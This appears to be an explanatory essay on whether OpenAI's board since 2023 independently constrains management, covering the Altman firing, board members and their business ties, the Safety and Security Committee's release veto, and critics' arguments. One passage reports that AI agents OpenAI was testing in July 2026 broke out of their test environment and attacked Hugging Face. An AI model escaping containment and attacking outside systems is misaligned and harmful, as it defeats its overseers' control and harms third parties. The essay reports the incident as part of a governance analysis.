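# Whether OpenAI's board since 2023 is an independent check on management

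## The board that replaced the one that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI, the American company that develops ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. By October 2025 that subsidiary was worth about $500 billion, and the nonprofit still controlled it. Formally, the directors of a charity can therefore overrule the managers of one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Observers disagree about whether the directors use that power or mostly approve what management proposes. The disagreement goes back to November 2023, when an earlier board used its power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but had to reinstate him within days.

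On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. Altman was one of the board's six members, along with the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired it, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a strategist at a research centre on security and technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman under bylaws that let a majority dismiss any director without warning or a formal meeting. Altman learned of his dismissal five to ten minutes before it took effect. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

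Brockman and several senior researchers resigned the same day. Microsoft, a partner and major investor, pressed for Altman's return, and so did Thrive Capital, which was leading a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board named two replacement chief executives in three days. On 20 November Microsoft gave Altman and Brockman a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the firing.

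Altman had returned as chief executive by 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined him, with Taylor as chairman. As part of the deal, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors.

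### Who has sat on the board since

Thirteen people have served on the nonprofit's board since Altman returned as chief executive, and eleven serve on it now. The professions below come from OpenAI's announcements and the organisation chart kept by the technology news site The Information.

| Director | Profession | Joined | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before November 2023 | Both boards |
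| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, co-founder of the startup Sierra | November 2023 | Chairs both boards |
| Larry Summers | Economist, former US Treasury secretary | November 2023 | Resigned November 2025 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Both boards |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both boards |
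| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony Corporation | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart | March 2024 | Off the board by June 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Both boards |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Nonprofit's board only |
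| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | January 2025 | Both boards |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | September 2026 | Nonprofit's board only |

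Only D'Angelo remains of the four directors who removed Altman (Inside Philanthropy). Sutskever's exit left the board without an AI researcher for almost nine months, until OpenAI appointed Kolter, who studies the safety and robustness of machine-learning systems. Nakasone had joined shortly before Kolter and immediately became a member of the board's safety committee (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI said Ogunlesi would add experience in corporate finance and infrastructure investment.

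Neither of the two departures seems to have resulted from a quarrel with management. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that Summers resigned on 19 November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He was giving up his other public roles at the same time. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Simo would become its chief executive of applications, "reporting directly to" Altman, whom she had overseen for the previous year.

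The three newest directors' appointments suggest different priorities. Vélez and Vince run large financial companies, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointment on 21 July as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation cited their philanthropy and experience leading global institutions. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit devoted to it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined both boards on 9 September, but the OpenAI Foundation specified that he has a vote on the nonprofit's board and is only an observer on the company's. OpenAI had announced no further change by early December 2026.

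### Two boards and one committee

OpenAI has two boards because it reorganised in October 2025, on conditions it had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Each has its own board, with the nonprofit's board above the company's.

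The nonprofit controls the company through Class N shares, a special class of stock that only it holds and that carries the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the company's shares when the restructuring closed, while Microsoft held 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI says the nonprofit appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, only the nonprofit can hire directors, but it shares the right to fire them. A director could therefore lose the seat without the nonprofit's agreement, although the nonprofit would still choose the successor.

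Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend its meetings without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance", but it also means that when the nonprofit's board supervises the company's board, nine people are supervising themselves. The separation that matters for oversight is therefore between the directors and the executives, and it is incomplete because Altman votes on both boards.

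The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the part of OpenAI's structure designed most directly to block management's decisions. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, chaired by Kolter, and its remit covers safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. It can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) says this power "supposedly" amounts to an effective right of approval over the company's actions, and counts it among the few things the public kept in a restructuring that the group otherwise considers a major loss.

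The directors' duties depend on which board they are sitting on. Directors of an ordinary American corporation owe it care and loyalty, and loyalty ultimately means serving the stockholders' financial interest. A charity has no stockholders, so a nonprofit director owes loyalty to the charity's purpose, here OpenAI's mission, and the official who can sue over a breach is usually a state attorney general. The directors of OpenAI's company fall between the two, because public benefit corporation law requires them to balance stockholders' returns against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people its business affects.

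According to Not For Private Gain, directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when they decide questions of safety and security. Suppose management wants to release a model in March and a director thinks the safeguards need until June. Three months of lost revenue is not supposed to count as a reason to release the model sooner, though a member of the company's board could properly consider such a loss in a decision about price or marketing.

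This duty is a weaker restraint than it may sound, because it limits the reasons a director may act on but not the decision itself. A director can sincerely believe that the mission is best served by OpenAI reaching advanced AI before its rivals, and so vote with management every time. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to side with management, since its budget for charitable work grows with the value of the business its directors oversee. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

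### What would count as an independent check

A board is an independent check on management, in the sense used from here on, if it meets four conditions:

- It learns what matters, early enough to do something about it.
- It has the power to act, in practice as well as in law.
- Its members are free of the people they oversee.
- It sometimes acts against those people's wishes.

The 2023 board is a useful test of the definition because it was clearly willing to act, but it fell short in other ways. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told directors about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the board was badly informed for a long time before it fired Altman. It was also not wholly independent of management. Sutskever, a board member, was an executive under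 Altman, and Altman had reduced his role only the month before, so even a well-founded vote could be blamed on a personal grievance.

The previous board's worst failure was that it could not enforce its decision to fire Altman. The bylaws let four directors dismiss a chief executive, and no court or regulator stood in their way, but they had nobody to run the company afterwards. Most of the staff were ready to follow Altman out, Microsoft had given him somewhere to go, and within five days the directors' legal power was of little use. The present board has the same kind of legal power and faces the same practical limit, at least as long as employees and investors would side with the chief executive again. Its members probably keep this in mind, though the boardroom evidence that could confirm it is private.

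The conditions also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Legal powers are written down, and business ties can be traced through company announcements and the press. What directors knew, and when, usually comes out only after something has gone wrong. Whether they act against management's wishes is the hardest to check, though it should be the easiest.

### Why a lack of vetoes proves little

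OpenAI's board has rarely refused management anything in public, but this does not show that it is a rubber stamp, because a strong board and a weak one can leave the same record. Executives who expect a refusal usually sound out the directors before a vote, then drop the proposal or change it so that it will pass. A board that approves everything without reading it also produces unanimous votes. Competent managers may also mostly propose things that a careful and independent director would support.

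It helps to know how often ordinary boards say no. Boardrooms are private and such figures are scarce, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, used detailed minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Their 2011 working paper of the same title describes the sample, which covers one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and includes 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The minutes record what each person present said. They coded 2,459 items by hand, of which 1,422 were decisions and the rest updates. For each decision, they noted whether the board had followed the chief executive's proposal, whether directors had asked for more information, and whether directors had taken an initiative of their own, from revising the details of a lease to writing a new policy.

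Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call the boards they studied "active monitors", although the boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, only 2.5% of the time and had only one option in front of them in 99% of cases. (The disagreement figure is 3.3% in the working paper's abstract, but 2.5% in its text and in the published article.) The boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's line in a vote. An outsider counting vetoes would miss most of this activity.

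In a finding closely relevant to OpenAI, the minutes showed that the board had forced out the chief executive in at least two cases where nobody could have known this from public information. But the minutes leave out whatever directors and chief executives say to each other outside the meeting, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge.

If a board opposes management on 2.5% of decisions, and the public sees ten decisions, the chance that all ten show agreement is 0.975^10, or about 78%. Ten approvals in a row are therefore what we should expect even from a board this active. But this assumes the ten decisions are typical, and the OpenAI board decisions that become public tend to be large ones, where a vigilant board would presumably object more often. If such a board opposed one large decision in five, it would approve ten in a row only about 11% of the time. A lack of objections is therefore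 some evidence about the board's independence when the decisions are major and contested, but almost none when they are routine. How strong that evidence is depends on a rate of objection that nobody has measured.

The Israeli companies are an imperfect comparison in other ways. Nine of the eleven belonged entirely to the state. Ministers appointed their directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company performed. Such directors had little financial reason to please the chief executive and little reason to fight. Israeli law barred the companies' chief executives from being directors, though they attended nearly every meeting. Altman has a vote on OpenAI's board. The law also required the companies to behave like any other business, so directors and managers were at least meant to have the same goal. OpenAI's nonprofit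 directors must serve a mission that may conflict with the company's commercial interest, which is a reason to expect them to disagree with management more than the directors in the sample did.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that their sample is relevant more widely because the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and composition, and behaved much as directors of American companies describe in interviews. That argument is fair for companies in general, but harder to apply to a charity that controls one of the world's leading AI developers. The 2.5% figure is better read as a warning against expecting many vetoes than as a standard that OpenAI's board should meet.

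## Three views of whether the board constrains management

Vetoes are too rare and too private to show whether OpenAI's board is an independent check, so people argue mostly from its legal powers, its members' ties and the few decisions that have become public. OpenAI and its chairman, Bret Taylor, present the board as a working check on management. Several campaign groups say it mostly approves what management has already decided. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, doubt that any AI company's board can resist commercial pressure, and want governments to provide the check instead.

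None of them has published a step-by-step argument. The premises below come from their articles, letters and court testimony, arranged in the order that makes the strongest case.

### The exchange in The Economist

The old and new directors argued in public in late May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Toner and McCauley warned in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and called for regulation. According to the AI news site The Decoder, they also accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

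Taylor and Larry Summers, then a director, replied in the same magazine within the week. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they agreed AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI had discussed it with government officials. They rejected the accusations against Altman, whom they called "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024). They pointed to the WilmerHale investigation and said the board was acting on safety. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a safety and security committee led by directors.

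Taylor and Summers conceded less than they seemed to when they supported regulation, because a company can support regulation and still believe that its board does the job well. They based their defence of the board on the investigation and their own dealings with Altman.

Their dealings with Altman are weak evidence, because directors cannot easily notice what an executive has not told them. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that month that Altman had always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for whatever worried the board, and that the four directors who fired him took years to conclude that they could not believe him. A new board would probably have found him forthcoming after six months whether or not she is right.

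The investigation is better evidence, since WilmerHale could compare Altman's account with other people's. It found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. That counts against the popular story that the old board had discovered a dangerous technology, but it fits Toner's account well, since she also described a loss of trust. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" only partly settles whether the directors were right to lose that trust.

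The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, accepted the reply's statement about talks with governments but questioned whether Taylor and Summers had written it in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he argued that the old directors had shown good faith by giving up their seats to prevent the company's collapse.

### The board as a working check

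Taylor and Summers were defending a board that had existed for six months. OpenAI has a stronger case now, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Experienced people from outside the company make up almost the whole board, and Altman is the only executive on it.
2. The nonprofit's safety committee, the SSC, does not include Altman, and its chair has no seat on the company's board.
3. The SSC can halt a model's release, and the nonprofit can replace the company's directors.
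4. The directors have used their authority, both over OpenAI's structure and over its models.
5. The board is therefore a real constraint on management.

The second premise was not true when Taylor and Summers wrote, because Altman was one of the committee's original members and did not leave until September 2024. The legal power in the third premise came later, when OpenAI accepted the state's conditions for its restructuring in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the SSC may halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because management has a large part in writing those thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them could do little about a model that passed a lenient test.

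OpenAI's critics largely accept that the nonprofit has power over the company. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that campaigned against the restructuring. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they write that the nonprofit has "almost complete control" over who sits on the company's board, and could keep that control even if it sold its entire financial stake. They mean this as a warning to investors, who might buy shares without realising that a charity can overrule the business.

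OpenAI can cite its change of plan in 2025 as evidence that directors use their authority. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided "after serious deliberation" to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI can also cite testimony by Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, that the committee has formally asked for two model releases to be delayed.

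OpenAI's case that its board constrains management is weakest in assuming that the board will use its powers when needed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks and makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can step in, but if it does nothing, management's decision stands. OpenAI's case therefore assumes that the committee hears about problems early and understands them well enough to object.

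It also assumes that the relevant decisions reach the committee. The company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", as Aguilar and Bracy point out, and Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has never explained how it interprets the phrase. Releasing a new model surely counts, but it is less clear whether a military contract or a choice about how closely to monitor an internal test does. If management can classify such decisions as ordinary business, even a strong SSC veto may cover very little.

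Taylor's own testimony is awkward for his case. In 2026 he testified in the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may be too harsh, because the question was about research staff, and a supervisor does not have to do the work it supervises. Still, Taylor described the nonprofit's role without mentioning oversight, the function his case depends on.

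Christiano (2026), the newest member of the SSC, calls the committee's role important and challenging in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, but writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asks outsiders to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His presence helps OpenAI's case, since a committee meant only to approve things would be an odd place for someone with these opinions. But his advice is also a reason not to rely on the board's own account of how vigilant it is.

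The strongest evidence that the board is not a working check would be proof that the SSC learned of serious incidents from the press, or that management released a model over the committee's objection. Evidence that management had wanted every delay the committee requested anyway would also count against the board, but this would be harder to establish.

### The board as a ratifier

Most of the argument that the board ratifies management's decisions comes from three texts. The most detailed is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment, signed by five people from the advocacy organisations Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The bluntest is the *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared about a year after the restructuring. The oldest is *The OpenAI Files*, which the watchdog groups the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project published in June 2025.

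The *Report Card* is unsigned, but EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it. The text mentions a letter that "we wrote" to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026, and quotes the letter's complaint that the board lacks "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced a letter to Bonta that month and described its contents in almost the same words.

Together, the three texts support this argument:

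1. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, and many have other business ties to it.
2. The nonprofit has no known staff of its own for checking what the company tells it, and the members of the SSC work part-time.
3. Directors who rely on management for their information, and who share in its commercial aims, will usually accept what it proposes.
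4. The board will therefore mostly ratify management's decisions, whatever its formal powers.

The groups hold this position with different degrees of confidence. The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that it was "never realistic" to expect the mission to come before profits. Not For Private Gain has a well-informed suspicion rather than a firm conclusion, and writes of "early warning signs". It calls the SSC's delays encouraging, but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee asked for them. Its earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as contrary to the charitable mission, but also as "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

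According to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), The OpenAI Files draws on hundreds of sources to describe how an idealistic nonprofit became an "unaccountable Big Tech giant", and it accuses Altman of lying repeatedly to directors. The report is more useful on the board's history than on its present powers, because it was written four months before OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's conditions and some of the feared effects of the restructuring did not happen in the expected form.

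The argument depends mostly on its third premise, a generalisation about how people behave. The premise is plausible, but ties can influence people in different ways. The head of a bank that uses OpenAI's products, for example, might care more about their reliability than about how soon the next model comes out. Ties make deference more likely, but they do not show how anyone voted.

Critics tend to overlook that the overlap between the boards also keeps directors informed, because a director who sits on the company's board sees its budgets, plans and problems as they arise. A wholly separate board would be more independent of the company but might know less about it, and ignorance was one of the old board's main weaknesses. Critics could reasonably reply that independent staff would give separate directors their own source of information. Whether directors have such staff therefore matters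 more than how many of them sit on both boards.

On staff, however, the critics are arguing from a lack of public evidence. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no sign of anyone hired to help oversee the company. The company must provide the nonprofit with personnel and resources under an agreement that neither has published, so the nonprofit could have such help without outsiders knowing. OpenAI has announced its philanthropic hires and no oversight hires, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

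The *Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as something OpenAI did barely in time and probably for publicity. It may be right about the motive. But if a broken condition shows that the board is weak and a fulfilled one shows that it did the minimum, then nothing the board does could count in its favour.

Not For Private Gain makes its suspicion testable by listing what it wants OpenAI to disclose. The list includes when and why the SSC used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, when it learned of safety incidents, and how directors handle conflicts between their two roles. The answers could strengthen or weaken the group's case.

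The strongest evidence against the view that the board only ratifies management's decisions would be a documented case in which management wanted something valuable, the directors refused or changed it, and management complied. Kolter's testimony comes close. If it is accurate, that view is false, and the remaining dispute is whether such cases are typical of important decisions.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. EyesOnOpenAI spent more than a year arguing that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent body, a demand that makes more sense if the present board is weak. Taylor is defending his own work, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

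### The case for a check from outside

Toner and McCauley's argument reaches beyond OpenAI. With their later testimony in the Musk trial, it can be put like this:

1. Companies developing advanced AI face pressure from investors, employees and rivals, and the pressure grows with the money at stake.
2. In November 2023 a board with full legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and the will to do so, had to reverse itself within five days.
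3. Any company's board needs management for its information, and needs employees and investors to accept its decisions.
4. Society therefore cannot rely on such boards to restrain AI companies, and governments must do it.

Ilya Sutskever's testimony shows how this pressure can work on a director. He had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and then voted to remove him. According to Fortune (2026), he told the court that he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He could sign without changing his mind about Altman, because once most of the staff had threatened to leave, the choice was between a chief executive he distrusted and no company. A director who cares about the mission can reasonably give in at that point, and a chief executive who knows this has less reason to fear dismissal.

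McCauley's testimony suggests that the old board was struggling well before the firing. She described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her doubts are more credible than an outsider's because she served on the board, but she testified after losing her seat in a bitter dispute.

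Toner and McCauley's charges against Altman make it harder to generalize from OpenAI in 2023 to every AI company, as they do. If the old board failed because Altman was unusually good at resisting oversight, an ordinary board might be sufficient with a more candid chief executive. If it failed because of profit incentives, replacing him would have changed little. Both causes may have contributed, and one case is not enough to separate them.

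Other companies offer a partial test of the claim that no company's board can be relied on. Anthropic, a rival developer, has a trust designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. If a body like this one day stops a profitable release and the company accepts the decision, the claim will look too broad. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", which could also be said of OpenAI's SSC.

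The argument also depends on outsiders being better placed than directors to constrain management, and events in the second half of 2026 give it mixed support. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names as a defendant the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company.

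A court order is harder to resist than a director's objection, because employees cannot cancel it by threatening to resign. But the lawsuit came about four months after the attack. Bonta, the California Attorney General, had also negotiated the restructuring himself, and announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions his office obtained ensured "safety will be prioritized". An outside authority can punish and deter, but to prevent a particular accident it needs to know beforehand what is happening inside the company.

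Outside experts with access to the company could supply some of that knowledge. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. This is to OpenAI's credit, but it also means that OpenAI can limit or withdraw the access, so the scheme is not the kind of check that Toner and McCauley had in mind.

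People who think the board ratifies decisions often want outside help too, but they want it to repair the board. Toner and McCauley's argument implies that repairs would not be enough. EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. It has also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales in the United States, to pause OpenAI's stock-market listing or attach conditions to it until the company discloses its governance risks. A critic quoted by LAist wanted the SSC to be more independent, hoping that "a truly independent body" would protect the mission better than one influenced at all by profits.

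OpenAI's internal and external checks depend on each other. The attorneys general secured the current terms of the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, and the committee can act sooner than they can. This counts against the view that the board's authority comes from the board alone, and against the idea that governments must choose between regulating AI companies and relying on their boards.

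If a board repeatedly imposed decisions that went against management's interests, and stayed in place despite the reaction of employees and investors, that would be strong evidence against Toner and McCauley's pessimism about boards. There would be less reason to share their confidence in governments if regulators proved as slow, as poorly informed or as open to industry pressure as the directors they were supposed to replace.

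### How little outsiders can see

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School who studies nonprofits, raises a difficulty for all three positions. She told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Even so, she thinks the settlement with the attorneys general protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worries about directors who sit on both boards, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

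Much of what the public does know came out because someone forced its disclosure or because something went wrong. Kolter and Taylor described the nonprofit's work while testifying in a lawsuit, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. This makes the public record unrepresentative, because people rarely sue over decisions the board handled well. But some failures have probably stayed private too, so it is unclear whether the record makes the board look better or worse than it is.

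Two documents could make more information public. The company must report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report as of September 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to describe the SSC's role there. A stock-market listing would also require a prospectus, which gives investors an account of a company's business and risks. Aguilar and Bracy fear that the prospectus may contain less than it should, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable listings.

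### The questions in dispute

The three positions lead to different expectations about six parts of the board's record:

1. **Are the directors free of management and of the company's commercial success?** OpenAI's case needs most of them to be independent in substance as well as by the company's own definition. Critics expect to find business ties that would make it costly for directors to say no.

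2. **How did the board respond when safety staff left and the equity clawback became public in 2024?** The clawback was a set of exit terms that let OpenAI cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign, or broke, a promise not to disparage the company. An active board would have investigated and made changes of its own, while a passive one would have left the matter to management.

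3. **Who set the terms of the restructuring?** OpenAI credits its board's deliberation as well as its talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general, whereas EyesOnOpenAI says its own campaign pushed California to investigate. If the nonprofit kept control mainly because the state insisted, the episode supports Toner and McCauley more than it supports Taylor.

4. **Has the board delayed or stopped a launch that management wanted?** It matters how long any delay lasted, what it cost, and whether management would have waited anyway.

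5. **What did the board know about the agent incidents of 2026, and what did it do?** The SSC cannot have been an effective check on risks that nobody told it about. If it did know, the question becomes why the tests continued.

6. **Can the board correct Altman?** The old directors found that they could dismiss him only on paper. Evidence that the present board has limited his outside interests, or overruled him and made the decision stick, would count for Taylor's position and against both of the others.

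## How independent the directors are

If independence just means not being an employee, every director except Altman is independent. The board looks much less independent if directors must also have no business ties to OpenAI. A third test is whether directors owe their seats to Altman, the chief executive, which is hard to judge because OpenAI reveals little about how it finds them.

### Who picks the directors and who judges them

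The nonprofit's board appears to fill its own seats. Under the 2023 bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove a member, which left the board "answerable only to itself", as *Non-profit motives* put it after Altman's firing. The nonprofit's board also appoints every director of the company. Altman has one of the nonprofit board's eleven votes, so he cannot appoint or remove a director alone.

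Investors have a limited say over the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its original 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to favour it. Investors would therefore probably struggle to remove a director whom the nonprofit's board wants to keep.

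The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The directors therefore decide whether their fellow directors are independent, and the agreement sets no limit on how large a business tie may be. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the company's board would read the standard too narrowly.

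A numerical limit would be clearer but not necessarily stricter. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, for example, a listed company's director is not independent if he or she works for a firm whose yearly payments to the company exceed $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater. A bank as large as BNY could spend more than $300 million a year on OpenAI's products without its chief executive failing that test.

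OpenAI's website listed seven of the nonprofit's directors as independent in June 2026, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. The agreement's independence standard applies to the company's board, however, and the list does not show who meets it. As of September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed which of the company's directors it counts as independent, how it decides, or what its conflict-of-interest policy contains. The company is also supposed to have committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations, but there was no public confirmation that they existed.

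A prospectus would normally contain answers to several of these questions. OpenAI has already filed for a stock-market listing, but confidentially (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, June 2026).

### The directors' business ties

Taylor probably has the closest business tie of any director except Altman. He is chief executive of Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models to build chatbots for businesses. He launched it in February 2024, three months after he became OpenAI's chairman, and by then it had raised $110 million, according to Fortune (2024). The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI also counts Sierra among its "Frontier Partners". Taylor therefore chairs the board of one of Sierra's suppliers, and Sierra has an interest in what OpenAI charges, which models it releases and when.

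Taylor told Fortune that he saw no inherent conflict between the two jobs and promised to recuse himself whenever they might overlap. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had been more cautious, giving up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI startups he was involved in.

D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service gives people access to chatbots from several developers. Not For Private Gain describes Poe as a major OpenAI customer. D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. But Poe already offered OpenAI's models when he voted to fire Altman, so running a customer of OpenAI did not stop him from opposing its management.

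Ogunlesi's tie is less direct. His investment firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. The fund should do better if AI developers keep needing more computing power, so it could be hurt a little if OpenAI or any other large developer slowed down, even one it never did business with.

The two newest dual-board directors, Vélez of Nubank and Vince of BNY, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. Both companies are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Taylor seems to regard this kind of experience as a qualification. According to Dina, he said when they joined that it would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". Vélez's and Vince's ties to OpenAI look weaker than Taylor's, since a large bank can change software suppliers more easily than a startup can rebuild its main product.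 The amount each bank pays OpenAI is not public.

Recusal works well when a conflict involves a fairly narrow decision. If OpenAI negotiates a contract with Sierra, Taylor can leave the room and the others can decide. It works badly for larger questions, such as how soon to release a model that Sierra, Poe and both banks might use. If all four men stepped aside from every decision that affected business customers, only five of the company's nine directors would remain, including Altman. There seems to be no public record of how often Taylor has recused himself as promised, or of what the other directors do.

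### Debts to the chief executive

It is harder to trace whether a director owes Altman the seat than to trace a business tie. D'Angelo plainly does not feel bound to Altman. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists him as a director since April 2018, and he voted to fire Altman five years later.

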